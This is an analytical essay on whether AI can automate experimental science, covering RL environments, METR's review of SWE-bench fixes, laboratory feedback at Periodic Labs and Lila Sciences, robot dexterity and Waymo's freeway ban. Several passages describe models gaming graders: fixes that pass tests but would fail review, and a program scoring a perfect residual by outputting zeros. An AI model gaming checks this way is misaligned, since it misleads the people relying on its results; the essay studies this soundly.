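Much of Reed's evidence concerns how AI companies give models new abilities. He writes that one engineer builds each RL environment, spending a week patching one failure seen in a leading model. His source, Mechanize's description of its engineers' work, differs in some details. An engineer spends the week on one task, and an environment contains many tasks. Engineers do look for specific weaknesses in current models, as Reed says, but the company wants each task to be hard for several reasons. AI already does part of the building, and most of the effort goes into making the grader fair and reliable.

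A bigger problem is that Mechanize describes how long a task takes to write, not how much a model learns by practising it. A good physics exercise may also take days to write and target one misunderstanding, yet students who do enough of these exercises can solve problems that aren't in the book.

Mechanize expects something similar of models. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree with Reed that skills learned through RL currently carry over poorly. They predict that training in thousands of varied environments will change this, as training on huge amounts of varied text did for language. They estimate that this training would take around 10,000 years of practice, measured by the time people would need for the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, or about six years of practice at five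 minutes each.

Nobody will write that much practice by hand. If all of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff finished a task every week, they would produce fewer than 2,000 a year. Barnett and colleagues therefore propose having models rebuild existing software and checking the results against the original program's behaviour. *Echoverse* (2026) describes newer pipelines that already produce hundreds of environments and thousands of checkable tasks. So the assumption that each task takes an engineer a week is going out of date for software. It may hold up better for experiments, since there is no stock of finished experiments that a computer can rerun to check an attempt. Even Barnett and colleagues doubt that rebuilding software would lead to the automation of all labour. Reed says he is unconvinced by Mechanize's expectation that wider abilities will emerge.

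He also quotes Zhengdong Wang, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying that models used to gain abilities in bundles as they grew, whereas developers must now work to unlock each one. An almost identical line appears in Wang's *2024 letter* (2024), but there Wang attributes it to unnamed "AI doubters" and goes on to answer them, pointing out that when processor clock speeds stopped rising, engineers found other ways to make computers faster. Wang expects AI to pass every evaluation that people can state, and to fall short wherever they struggle to state one. This view is more optimistic than Reed's about AI in experimental science, because it is easy to state a test of whether an enzyme still works after an hour at 60 °C, though harder to state one for whether a result is worth following up.

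#### What the maintainers rejected

Reed's best-known evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, the programming test built from real fixes to open-source software. He writes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the AI submissions that automatic graders accept. The original study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, mixed with some human ones, without knowing which were which. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' strictness. After this adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would have failed review.

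Reed calls the graders AI, but they were ordinary software tests. The study also doesn't show, as he says it does, that developers can raise the test score without raising the rate at which maintainers accept fixes. Acceptance rose sharply between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude 4 Opus, many fixes that would have failed the tests instead worked but were badly written. METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, and describes this as weak evidence. When only the best model of each period counts, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The agents also had only one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to a reviewer. METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on the agents' abilities, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet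 4.5, is now well out of date.

The study does show that passing a partial check is different from doing the job. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* says that such environments fail to grade maintainability, meaning how easily others can later change the code. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to an open-source fix often check for that particular fix, so they can reject other good solutions. Laboratory measurements can mislead in both ways too. An enzyme might survive an hour at 60 °C in a clean tube but fail in detergent, or it might look inactive because the test used the wrong acidity.

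#### Some evidence of transfer

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, found that practice in one environment improved an open model, GLM 4.6, on tasks outside it, which would not happen if models improved only where they practised. They trained the model on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. Its success rate on 150 unseen tasks from the same firm rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved by 4.5 points on a test of calling software functions, 7.4 on another retail-support test, and 6.8 on long tasks spread across 32 applications.

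The last of these is the most informative, because its tasks least resemble selling computer parts. The gains outside the simulated firm were smaller than the gain inside it, and all of them involved operating software. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a reason to report that good environments teach general skills. Even so, the result is evidence against the strongest version of Reed's claim. He complains that AI companies have not demonstrated wider transfer, but researchers have seldom looked for it. According to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most open research trains models on a single domain, usually code or mathematics, and reports gains in that domain. Separate evidence addresses whether such gains extend to laboratory tasks.

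### What AI companies' spending implies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reaches a similar conclusion from what AI companies buy. They pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this spending is a waste if models will soon learn on the job as people do, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might use before starting work. If models won't soon learn that way, human-level AI isn't imminent. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who likens the billions spent on experts' worked examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to write down their rules.

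Patel agrees with Binder that robots mainly lack a good controller, but he thinks the solution is further away than Binder does. He argues that robotics companies are collecting examples of dish-washing and laundry-folding from a thousand homes because nobody has built a controller that learns the way people do.

In Patel's best example, a biologist told an AI researcher that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a microscope slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. A new colleague could learn how one laboratory prepares its slides from a few remarks, and then learn the next small task the same way, but nobody would build a separate training pipeline for each.

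One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for each company's particular habits, which he thinks most jobs depend on. Cotra replies that companies only need to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. He adds that if this were the plan, companies would not need to teach models to use PowerPoint as a consultant does.

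The spending is weaker evidence about timing than Patel suggests. A company that expected a much better learner in three years would still want to sell, this year, a model that can use Excel, and would still hedge in case it was wrong. His point that a system must already learn well to invent better learning is also doubtful, because AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations while remaining bad at things children do easily. The macrophage example is stronger, because the problem it describes would remain even if models got better at image classification.

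### Tacit knowledge

Reinhardt, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, shows how much a published method can leave out. A published method for growing carbon nanotubes might be to heat a carbon source to 800 °C in a reactor with a nickel catalyst. The experimenter must also know that the reactor needs three hours to reach an even temperature, that residue from the previous run affects the yield, that the catalyst must be particles of a certain size prepared in a certain way, and that the carbon source varies from batch to batch. Runs fail constantly, and the cause may be uneven heat, turbulent gas, a poisoned catalyst or a badly prepared surface. Experimenters identify the cause partly by how the equipment looks and sounds.

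Reinhardt also gives examples from other fields. Cells grow at different rates in different parts of an incubator because the temperature varies. Lasers drift out of alignment during the day as the building vibrates. He proposes new laboratories that would record everything their scientists do, from body-camera video to keystrokes.

Some of this knowledge is tacit only because nobody wrote it down. A model could learn to wait three hours, for example, from one sentence in a colleague's note. To recognise the sound of a healthy pump, a system needs a microphone and some experience of pumps. Residue from yesterday's run is specific to one reactor on one day, so no training set, however large, could include it in advance. A human expert new to that laboratory wouldn't know about it either.

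Measures of how exposed jobs are to AI may overlook much of this. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the database Binder used, on qualities including tacit knowledge and how much data exists. Science was among the most exposed occupations, and maintenance and construction were among the least. Science may rank high because a scientist's job, as a list of tasks, is mostly analysis, planning and writing, and the list would not show how often the analysis has to wait for equipment repairs.

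#### The factories whose staff vanish

In Lee's extreme thought experiment, chip factories lose all their staff and might stand idle for decades. In his debate with Cotra, he adds that these factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and that the remaining staff are there largely because machines break and repairing them takes very specific knowledge. He suspects that the difficulty of moving this expertise from Taiwan to the United States may be the main obstacle to building more factories. If so, the expertise is slow to acquire even for willing people with experts to teach them.

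Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work beforehand. This seems right about the leading factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese manufacturer, can make. The thought experiment is also limited because it removes all the experts overnight, when they would actually be there to teach the machines. But such training is much the same practice in the real economy that Reed thinks AI needs. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, asked about the many suppliers further up the chain, where the incentive to train AI is weaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work.

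Her other reply was that a capable enough AI could work such things out by trial and error. In a chip factory, the errors would ruin wafers and leave machines idle. But people must have learned much of what they know about these machines the same way, so the method works if someone can afford it. Lee's own forecast is compatible with this. When asked about AI directing people through cameras and earpieces, he said it could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. He seems to expect AI to acquire the specialists' knowledge well before robots can do their physical work.

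Binder's reply, that remote jobs need tacit knowledge too, has some support from Mechanize. Its engineers look for failures such as a model ignoring a project's unwritten conventions, or settling an important design question without asking the people it affects. These failures confirm that remote work requires a lot of tacit knowledge, but they also show that models have had trouble picking it up, so an AI that meets Binder's definition may be further away than models' programming scores would indicate. In a lab, the evidence may also be a smell or a slight resistance in a syringe, which even an AI that was excellent at inferring office habits would need a sensor to detect.

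### Learning on the spot

Reed's point that efficiency is useless without data is convincing for a system confined to a data centre and cut off from the world. If the same system ran a laboratory, it would have data from the first day, and the number of trials it needed would matter a great deal.

Suppose the enzyme experiment's control has failed for one of eight equally likely reasons, and each test gives a reliable yes or no. Checking the causes one at a time takes 4.4 tests on average. Choosing tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes takes three (log₂ 8). Now suppose the experimenter has read that one cause is behind 90% of such failures, with the other seven equally likely. Testing for that cause first, and halving the rest if necessary, takes about 1.3 tests on average. Reed thinks descriptive text teaches a model little about doing a task, but in this example it reduces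 the average number of tests by more than half, from 3 to 1.3.

The same arithmetic shows the limits of efficient learning, which can't reduce the number of tests below one or shorten the test itself. If a test requires growing bacteria, it may still take two days. The problem is harder when the real cause isn't on the list. Then the tests rule out everything the experimenter thought of, and progress depends on noticing something unexpected, which the sensors and bench experience help with.

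Reed also objects that automated researchers couldn't develop a good method of learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to try it on. They would have quite a variety, including games, software, mathematics and old experimental data, but whether it would be varied enough is an open question. Patel expects the ability to learn on the job to arrive gradually, perhaps reaching human level five to ten years after he wrote. The practice episodes in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test already allowed a modest form of this learning, though the scores don't show how much of the success came from practice.

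For experimental science, Reed's second premise is his strongest. Bench work is poorly recorded, especially when it fails, and better algorithms can't recover what nobody wrote down. His first reason for distrusting simulation is nearly as strong, because a simulator is least reliable where the science is new, which is where researchers most want answers. His premise about practice is weaker, since skills carry over between some digital tasks and a good learner might need only a few trials.

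The argument from markets hardly applies to physical science. One laboratory can test whether the enzyme survives at 60 °C without deploying anything across the economy, because the result, unlike sales of the detergent, doesn't depend on people's preferences. Reed's footnote about companies that recreate part of the economy for themselves is therefore more relevant to science than to his general argument. A company that wanted a model to practise experiments would need to own or rent a laboratory and keep it running long enough for the model to learn.

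## The view that laboratories can supply the missing feedback

Two American companies, Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, agree that AI lacks practice at experiments, and they are building laboratories to provide it. Fedus founded Periodic in 2025 with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on GNoME, a 2023 project that predicted many stable new crystals. Periodic's stated goal is a high-temperature superconductor, which carries electricity without resistance and needs less cooling than most superconductors. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes a plan to train a model on that problem and then adapt it for manufacturers to use in their own research. Lila works more broadly, on subjects including DNA, proteins, coatings and catalysts.

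Fedus asks people to imagine a superintelligent system that has read everything humans have written. It could throw out claims that contradict each other, run simulations, and arrive at several possible accounts of how a material behaves. It would still have to make the material and measure it to find out which account is true (Sina). In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, Cubuk gave a similar reason for starting the company, saying that experiments are extremely important in solid-state physics.

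### How an experiment becomes a score

Periodic describes nature as its RL environment. In an ordinary environment a program marks each attempt, and here a measurement does. Periodic's first laboratory makes materials by powder synthesis, which means mixing powdered ingredients and heating them until they react. A round of training there could go like this:

1. **Hypothesis.** The model proposes a compound that might have a useful property, perhaps after a simulation has ruled out unstable ones.
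2. **Experiment.** The model writes several recipes, with ingredients, temperatures and times, and machines or people carry them out.
3. **Measurement.** An instrument records what the powders turned into.
4. **Score.** Software turns the measurement into a number, such as the share of the sample that is the intended compound.
5. **Update.** Training makes the choices behind the high-scoring recipes more likely.

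Suppose four recipes produce samples containing 0%, 5%, 20% and 55% of the intended compound. Subtracting the mean of 20% gives advantages of −0.20, −0.15, 0 and +0.35, so training favours the last recipe even though its sample is barely half pure. If only samples above 90% had passed, all four would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. Many physical measurements are graded like this, which partly makes up for how few of them a laboratory can produce.

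A laboratory can also help a model without retraining it, by adding the results of each round of experiments to the prompt for the next. Researchers have disagreed about whether language models use such results at all. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this with CRISPR screens, in which biologists disable many genes to find the few that affect some trait of a cell. The language models chose which genes to try in each round, and all of them did worse when the earlier results were withheld, so they were learning from the experiments as well as recalling what they had read. A program trained specifically to choose the next genes did better than any of the language models.

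In Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), agents that received results after each round found 166–185% more of the relevant genes than random selection did. Some of that gain may have come from information about genes from the models' training.

Results can also become practice questions. Once a laboratory has measured a sample, a model can practice interpreting that measurement thousands of times without anyone repeating the experiment. This avoids much of the difficulty with the imagined laboratory that needed 31 years to produce enough results. But it trains only the skills that a stored result can test, such as reading data or predicting an outcome. If the model proposes a new recipe, a laboratory still has to test it.

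### What goes wrong with published results

Journals already contain millions of experimental results, but Fedus complains that the published results omit details, conflict with one another and leave out failures. Each complaint corresponds to a different problem for training.

If papers omit how fast the furnace heated up, a model will see the same recipe lead to different products and have no way to predict from the text which one to expect. If two groups reach opposite verdicts on one sample in five, a model that predicts the first group's verdicts perfectly will score only 80% when graded against the second group's. If chemists try 100 recipes and publish only the three that work, a model that always predicts success will be right about every published recipe even though it is wrong about 97 of the 100.

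In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), Periodic promises negative results as well as gigabytes of data from a single experiment. Fedus cares more about the context of the data than the volume. He says someone else's twenty-year-old simulation data are almost worthless without a record of what the researchers were trying to do and whether the result was good or bad.

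To record that context, Periodic tried having its scientists wear cameras around the laboratory, much as Reinhardt recommends, but they didn't like it. They now make voice recordings and upload their notebooks, according to Sina. This is easier for them, but it captures only what they think to mention, which leaves out most tacit knowledge.

### Rubrics, simulators and measurements

Real measurements are the most expensive way to grade scientific work, so developers also use rubrics and simulators, though both can give a high score to a wrong answer.

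#### Rubrics

To train a model to write research plans, developers can take the question from a published paper and have another model write a rubric for a good plan. For the detergent enzyme, the rubric might ask for an unaltered enzyme as a control, several repeats and a range of temperatures. A plan could satisfy every item and still propose a change that makes the enzyme fall apart, so this training can teach a model how to design a fair test but not which ideas will work.

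#### Simulators

With a simulator, the score measures agreement with a calculation. For example, a model can practise writing programs that predict how heat spreads along a metal rod. The programs solve the equation ∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x², where u is the temperature at position x and time t, and α describes how readily the metal conducts heat. The checker first confirms that the program runs. It then calculates the residual, ∂u/∂t − α ∂²u/∂x², which is zero wherever the answer obeys the equation, and compares the answer with a trusted solution. These scores are graded, so a slightly inaccurate program scores higher than a useless one.

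A program could easily cheat a check that used only the residual. If it reports a temperature of zero everywhere and at all times, the residual is zero, even if the rod began red hot. Comparing its output with the trusted solution catches this. But neither check would reveal that a real rod also loses heat to the air, because the equation leaves this out. Reinhardt makes a related point about simulations of molecules, which need parameters from experiments.

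A new material can look stable in physics calculations even when chemists have no plausible way to make it. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models searched for substances that conduct heat but not electricity, which could help cool stacked computer chips. All seven found new materials that would be stable according to the calculations, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run. Only one material from all seven models had a plausible synthesis route. Training on the calculations alone would have fully rewarded a model for the others too.

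*PLaID++* describes another difficulty in materials design. Chemists want many different candidates to test, but ordinary RL increases the probability of whatever scored well, so a model could earn high scores by proposing minor variations on one good crystal. *PLaID++* reports that applying RL naively to this problem does not work.

Biology often has no equations to check answers against. Developers can use another AI model, trained on past experiments, to predict what a cell will do, and reward answers that match its predictions. This is cheap, but it also rewards the model being trained for learning the predictor's mistakes.

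#### Measurements

A small experiment with dyes shows how to make a real measurement hard to cheat. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), an automated system secretly prepared four mixtures of two dyes each. A second system had to work out what was in them, using samples of the pure dyes, one 96-well plate, a limited supply of pipette tips and an overhead camera. It designed and ran its own tests, then gave its answers as probabilities. A separate instrument, which measured light absorption at four wavelengths, scored those answers against sealed samples.

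The system being tested could not touch the sealed samples, so it could not improve its score by altering them. Stating probabilities also discouraged bluffing. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecast that gives probability p to the true outcome loses −ln p points, which is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1.

The separate instrument matters because some pairs of dyes are hard to tell apart by colour. If the score had depended only on matching the colour in the camera image, a wrong pair that looked the same would have passed.

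Even in serious research, a real measurement can be given the wrong explanation. In 2023, a sharp drop in electrical resistance helped persuade a group of Korean researchers that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Other laboratories traced the drop to an impurity, copper sulphide. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that when an automated laboratory is searching for a conductive film, it discards any film that doesn't conduct. This keeps it from mistaking a non-conducting film for a conductive one, but the same measurement can't show why the successful films conduct.

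### Periodic Neon

In mid-September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Periodic trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. According to Sina, Periodic claims that Neon outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

X-ray diffraction is one of the main ways to determine how atoms are arranged in a crystal. X-rays reflect off layers of atoms, and the reflections reinforce one another only at certain angles. If the layers are a distance d apart and the X-rays have wavelength λ, this happens where nλ = 2d sin θ, with n a whole number and θ the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument plots intensity against 2θ. With a common X-ray source (λ = 0.154 nanometres), a peak at 2θ = 30° means the layers are about 0.3 nanometres apart.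 A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so the plot compresses information about a three-dimensional structure into a single curve. If the sample contains several compounds, their peaks overlap.

This skill is central to Periodic's method because a recipe can't be scored until someone or something has read the pattern. If the software mistakes an impurity for the intended compound, training will reward the wrong recipe. A model that reads patterns better therefore makes the process more reliable.

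But it has not discovered anything by doing so, because the sample already exists when the model receives the pattern. To discover a superconductor, Periodic would have to choose a promising compound, find a way to make it, and show that its resistance vanishes, and Neon's benchmark result covers none of those steps.

#### How much of this needs a laboratory?

Other researchers have used mostly simulated data to teach agents to read diffraction patterns. In *Verifiable pXRD*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) set 200 problems in which a model must work out a structure from its diffraction pattern and chemical composition. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not retrained at any stage, solved 27% of them with no tools. With programming tools and a crystal database, it solved 52%, and specialist crystallography software raised this to 57%. Adding guidance drawn from 50 separate practice problems raised it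 to 69%.

These simulated patterns come with an answer key, but a pattern from a new sample does not. The usual check is to calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and compare it with the measured one. If yᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, ŷᵢ the calculated one, and wᵢ a weight that reflects how precise the reading is, the mismatch is

R = √( Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ).

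A low R means the structure is consistent with the data, but as Chen, Bai and colleagues point out, it can't rule out other structures that fit equally well or better.

They also found a way for an agent to practise for real samples without solved examples. Software generated artificial patterns with known answers that resembled the laboratory's patterns. It used those answers to diagnose the agent's mistakes, then wrote instructions and tools to prevent them. On 15 patterns from real samples, the agent's proposals then fitted the data better, and it identified a compound missing from its reference library.

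So much of the progress in reading data needs no new experiments, but real patterns are still harder. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (Yu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an agent called Gan Jiang that identified single compounds without being told their composition.

| Test set | Kind of pattern | Gan Jiang | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP500 | Simulated | 96.3% | 58.0% |
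| RRUFF | Measured, from minerals | 81.8% | 58.5% |
| opXRD | Measured, from various laboratories | 40.8% | 26.5% |

The test sets contain different materials, so the drop from 96% to 41% isn't entirely due to the difference between simulation and measurement. It still suggests that Periodic's own data should be most useful for interpreting measured patterns. Periodic could check this by training one copy of Neon on simulated patterns and another on real ones, then testing both on samples from a laboratory whose data was in neither training set.

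### Lila's experimental records

Lila Sciences is taking a broader approach. On its page *LILA's ADVANCED AI*, the company describes training a reasoning model on every hypothesis, design, result and interpretation that its laboratories produce, with experiments providing the rewards. It puts equipment for biology and materials science in the same building. In *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit*, it says it trains several models, including NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3, on the resulting data and hopes they will apply insights from one science to another.

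The hope is that what a model learns in one science will transfer to another, which goes further than anything Periodic has attempted with Neon. Lila could test this easily enough by training a model on its chemistry records alone and seeing whether the model became better at planning biology experiments.

Web Directions' *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, a summary of an interview with two of Lila's leaders, puts the company's dataset at 10 trillion tokens of reasoning that experiments have verified. Even if the dataset came from a million experiments, each would account for ten million tokens, or several million words. Most of it must therefore be text about experiments, much of it presumably written by models, with only a small share of measurements. It may be useful training material, but what a laboratory adds is correction of the model, and the number of tokens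 is little indication of how often that happened.

According to the interview, Lila also has internal benchmarks and plans to release parts of them. Until outsiders can run them, it will be hard to tell whether the experimental records made the model better at science or whether more training on scientific text would have done the same.

### More data than the scientists could interpret

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led Periodic's $300 million founding round, wrote in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that the bottleneck in these industries had been how slowly people run experiments. But Fedus found that soon after the laboratory opened, while it was still small, its scientists and engineers said they couldn't make sense of all the data and needed help.

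If a week of experiments takes three weeks to interpret, running the experiments faster only makes the backlog grow faster. A model that interprets data well would then speed up research even if the robots stayed the same. This is why Neon makes sense as a first product. The gains that Chen, Bai and colleagues got from ordinary software tools suggest that general-purpose models could also clear much of the backlog.

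This is one company's experience, and Periodic designed its laboratory to run many experiments. A group that waits three months for results from mice is unlikely to have the same problem. Still, Periodic's experience weakens the assumption that physical work is always the slow part.

### Where feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy

Periodic chose materials partly because the experiments are fairly quick, their results are reasonably clear and good simulators already exist. Much of biology has none of these advantages. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) explains that automated experiments are far harder to run there because making a molecule, producing it in cells and testing what it does are all slow and expensive. The paper focuses on aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen target, because researchers can test many at once and measure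 the failures as well as the successes. Starting with an easier molecule is sensible, but success with aptamers wouldn't show that the method works for drugs that have to survive in a human body.

Zitnik and colleagues describe biomedical feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy. They acknowledge that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but call the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal". They want systems that can follow a line of research for days or months, test ideas with computational tools and in laboratories and clinics, and keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it.

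Computational tools help with sparse feedback because they can eliminate weak ideas before anyone spends money on an experiment, though they may also eliminate some good ones. The record helps with delayed feedback because, when a result arrives three months late, the system can look up which idea the experiment was meant to test and what else the researchers were assuming at the time. Without the record, there would be no sensible way during training to determine which of the many choices made since then should get credit for the result.

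Dealing with noise mostly takes patience. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and each experiment is three times as likely to give a positive result if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 9. Two positive results multiply them by nine, making them even, and two more bring them to 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. A system that kept all four results could be fairly confident, even though no single experiment was conclusive.

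The calculation works only if the experiments are independent. If all four used the same contaminated batch of cells, the last three added almost no information. An AI system could detect this if the record included where the cells came from, which is another reason for Periodic and Lila to collect so much context.

Patel doubts that any laboratory could provide a useful reward for the largest scientific ideas. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards), he gives the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment of the 1880s. It looked for signs of the Earth's movement through the ether, a substance that physicists believed carried light, and found none. Physicists of the time concluded only that one theory of the ether was wrong, and it was Einstein who later abandoned the ether altogether. Scientists often recognise such a breakthrough decades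 later, when it has proved more fruitful than its rivals, which is too late to provide a reward during training.

This is a strong objection to training an AI Einstein by experiment. It matters much less for superconductor research, because a laboratory can cool a sample and measure its resistance the same day.

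## The view that bodies, repair and construction time set the pace

An AI system that could choose experiments and interpret the results as well as the best scientists would still need robots to carry them out, spare parts when the robots wore out, and a building to work in. Some people think these needs will slow AI for years, or even decades, after it can do the reasoning. *When Bits Hit Atoms*, a short essay on robotics, argues that extra computing power does not speed up a physical process, and that nobody can reset a real experiment the way a programmer resets a simulation.

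### Touch

In autumn 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the present way of training humanoid robots can't give them skilful hands. His companies have built robots for homes, factories and warehouses since long before the current boom. His latest company sells robots on wheels, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

Those makers hope to collect a huge number of examples and let a neural network find the patterns, an approach that worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks points out that in all three cases people had already learned to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers worked out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs, and cameras and writing do something similar for scenes and language. Because people developed these technologies to communicate across distance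 and time, the recordings contain what a person needs to understand them. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record what a fingertip feels, store it and play it back.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which helps people tighten their grip in time. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

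Robot training leaves out most information about touch. Figure and Tesla, which are building humanoid robots, announced that they would train them on videos of people doing tasks. These videos show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Other developers have a person steer a robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, then train a network to imitate the demonstrations. The person feels little or nothing through the robot's hand, so the demonstrations can't include skills that depend on touch. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson guesses that robots trained this way are accurate to one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

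Brooks prefers an experiment at MIT in which researchers fixed a robot hand to a glove. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel resistance at the joints, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks considers this a step forward but far from capturing what a person feels.

Language models learn from text and only have to produce text, whereas a robot trained on video has to produce forces, which the video doesn't contain. This difference weakens one reader's objection that robots might learn dexterity from enough video because language models learned to write about the world without seeing or touching it. Reed's distinction between a description of a task and the task itself applies here too.

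Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and far from what factory work demands. He gave the example of finding the right object by feel in a bag's inner pocket. The match films don't settle the dispute, because Brooks's claim is about learning, and the woman who lit the match with numb fingers in the films had learned to handle matches when she had normal feeling in them.

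Brooks's argument is strongest against robots that learn only by watching. A robot could instead practise unscrewing tube caps and get a reward whenever one came off, without any record of human touch. It would still need sensors good enough to detect a cap starting to slip, and fingers that could withstand the practice. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, and that most robot hands are still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

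### Repairs and the last few per cent

Lee's worries would remain even if robots had excellent hands. In his debate with Cotra, he describes visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

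Lee isn't sure why. He suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch doesn't earn enough to pay for much of that work. A humanoid has many more joints than a wheeled delivery robot. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days.

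Breakdowns matter more when a robot works slowly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, but this leaves out repairs. If the robot broke down every week and each repair cost $1,500, repairs would cost $78,000 a year. At a person's pace, the robot would do about $263,000 worth of work a year, so the owner could afford the repairs. At a quarter of that pace, it would do only about $66,000 worth, less than the cost of the repairs.

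Lee also expects people to keep doing the last 1% to 5% of most jobs for a long time, while companies automate the rest. A simple arm bolted to a factory floor can often do 90% of a task if someone sets a box of parts beside it. The arm is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, so the factory has little reason to buy a robot that could fetch the box itself.

Reliability follows a similar pattern. Lee recalls that about ten years ago the driverless-car company Waymo had software that handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a machine fails in a fraction f of its attempts, its chance of completing n attempts without failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−fn), which drops to 5% when fn is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 faultless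 attempts, and showing a failure rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. At ten minutes an attempt, one robot would need 50 hours for the first test and 208 days for the second. A hundred robots could finish the longer test in about two days, but engineers would have to restart it each time they changed the software to fix a failure.

### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it ran them in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had allowed its cars onto freeways in only five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

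On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem came back. Despite the article's title, the order covered only California, and Waymo chose to pause freeway rides everywhere else. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

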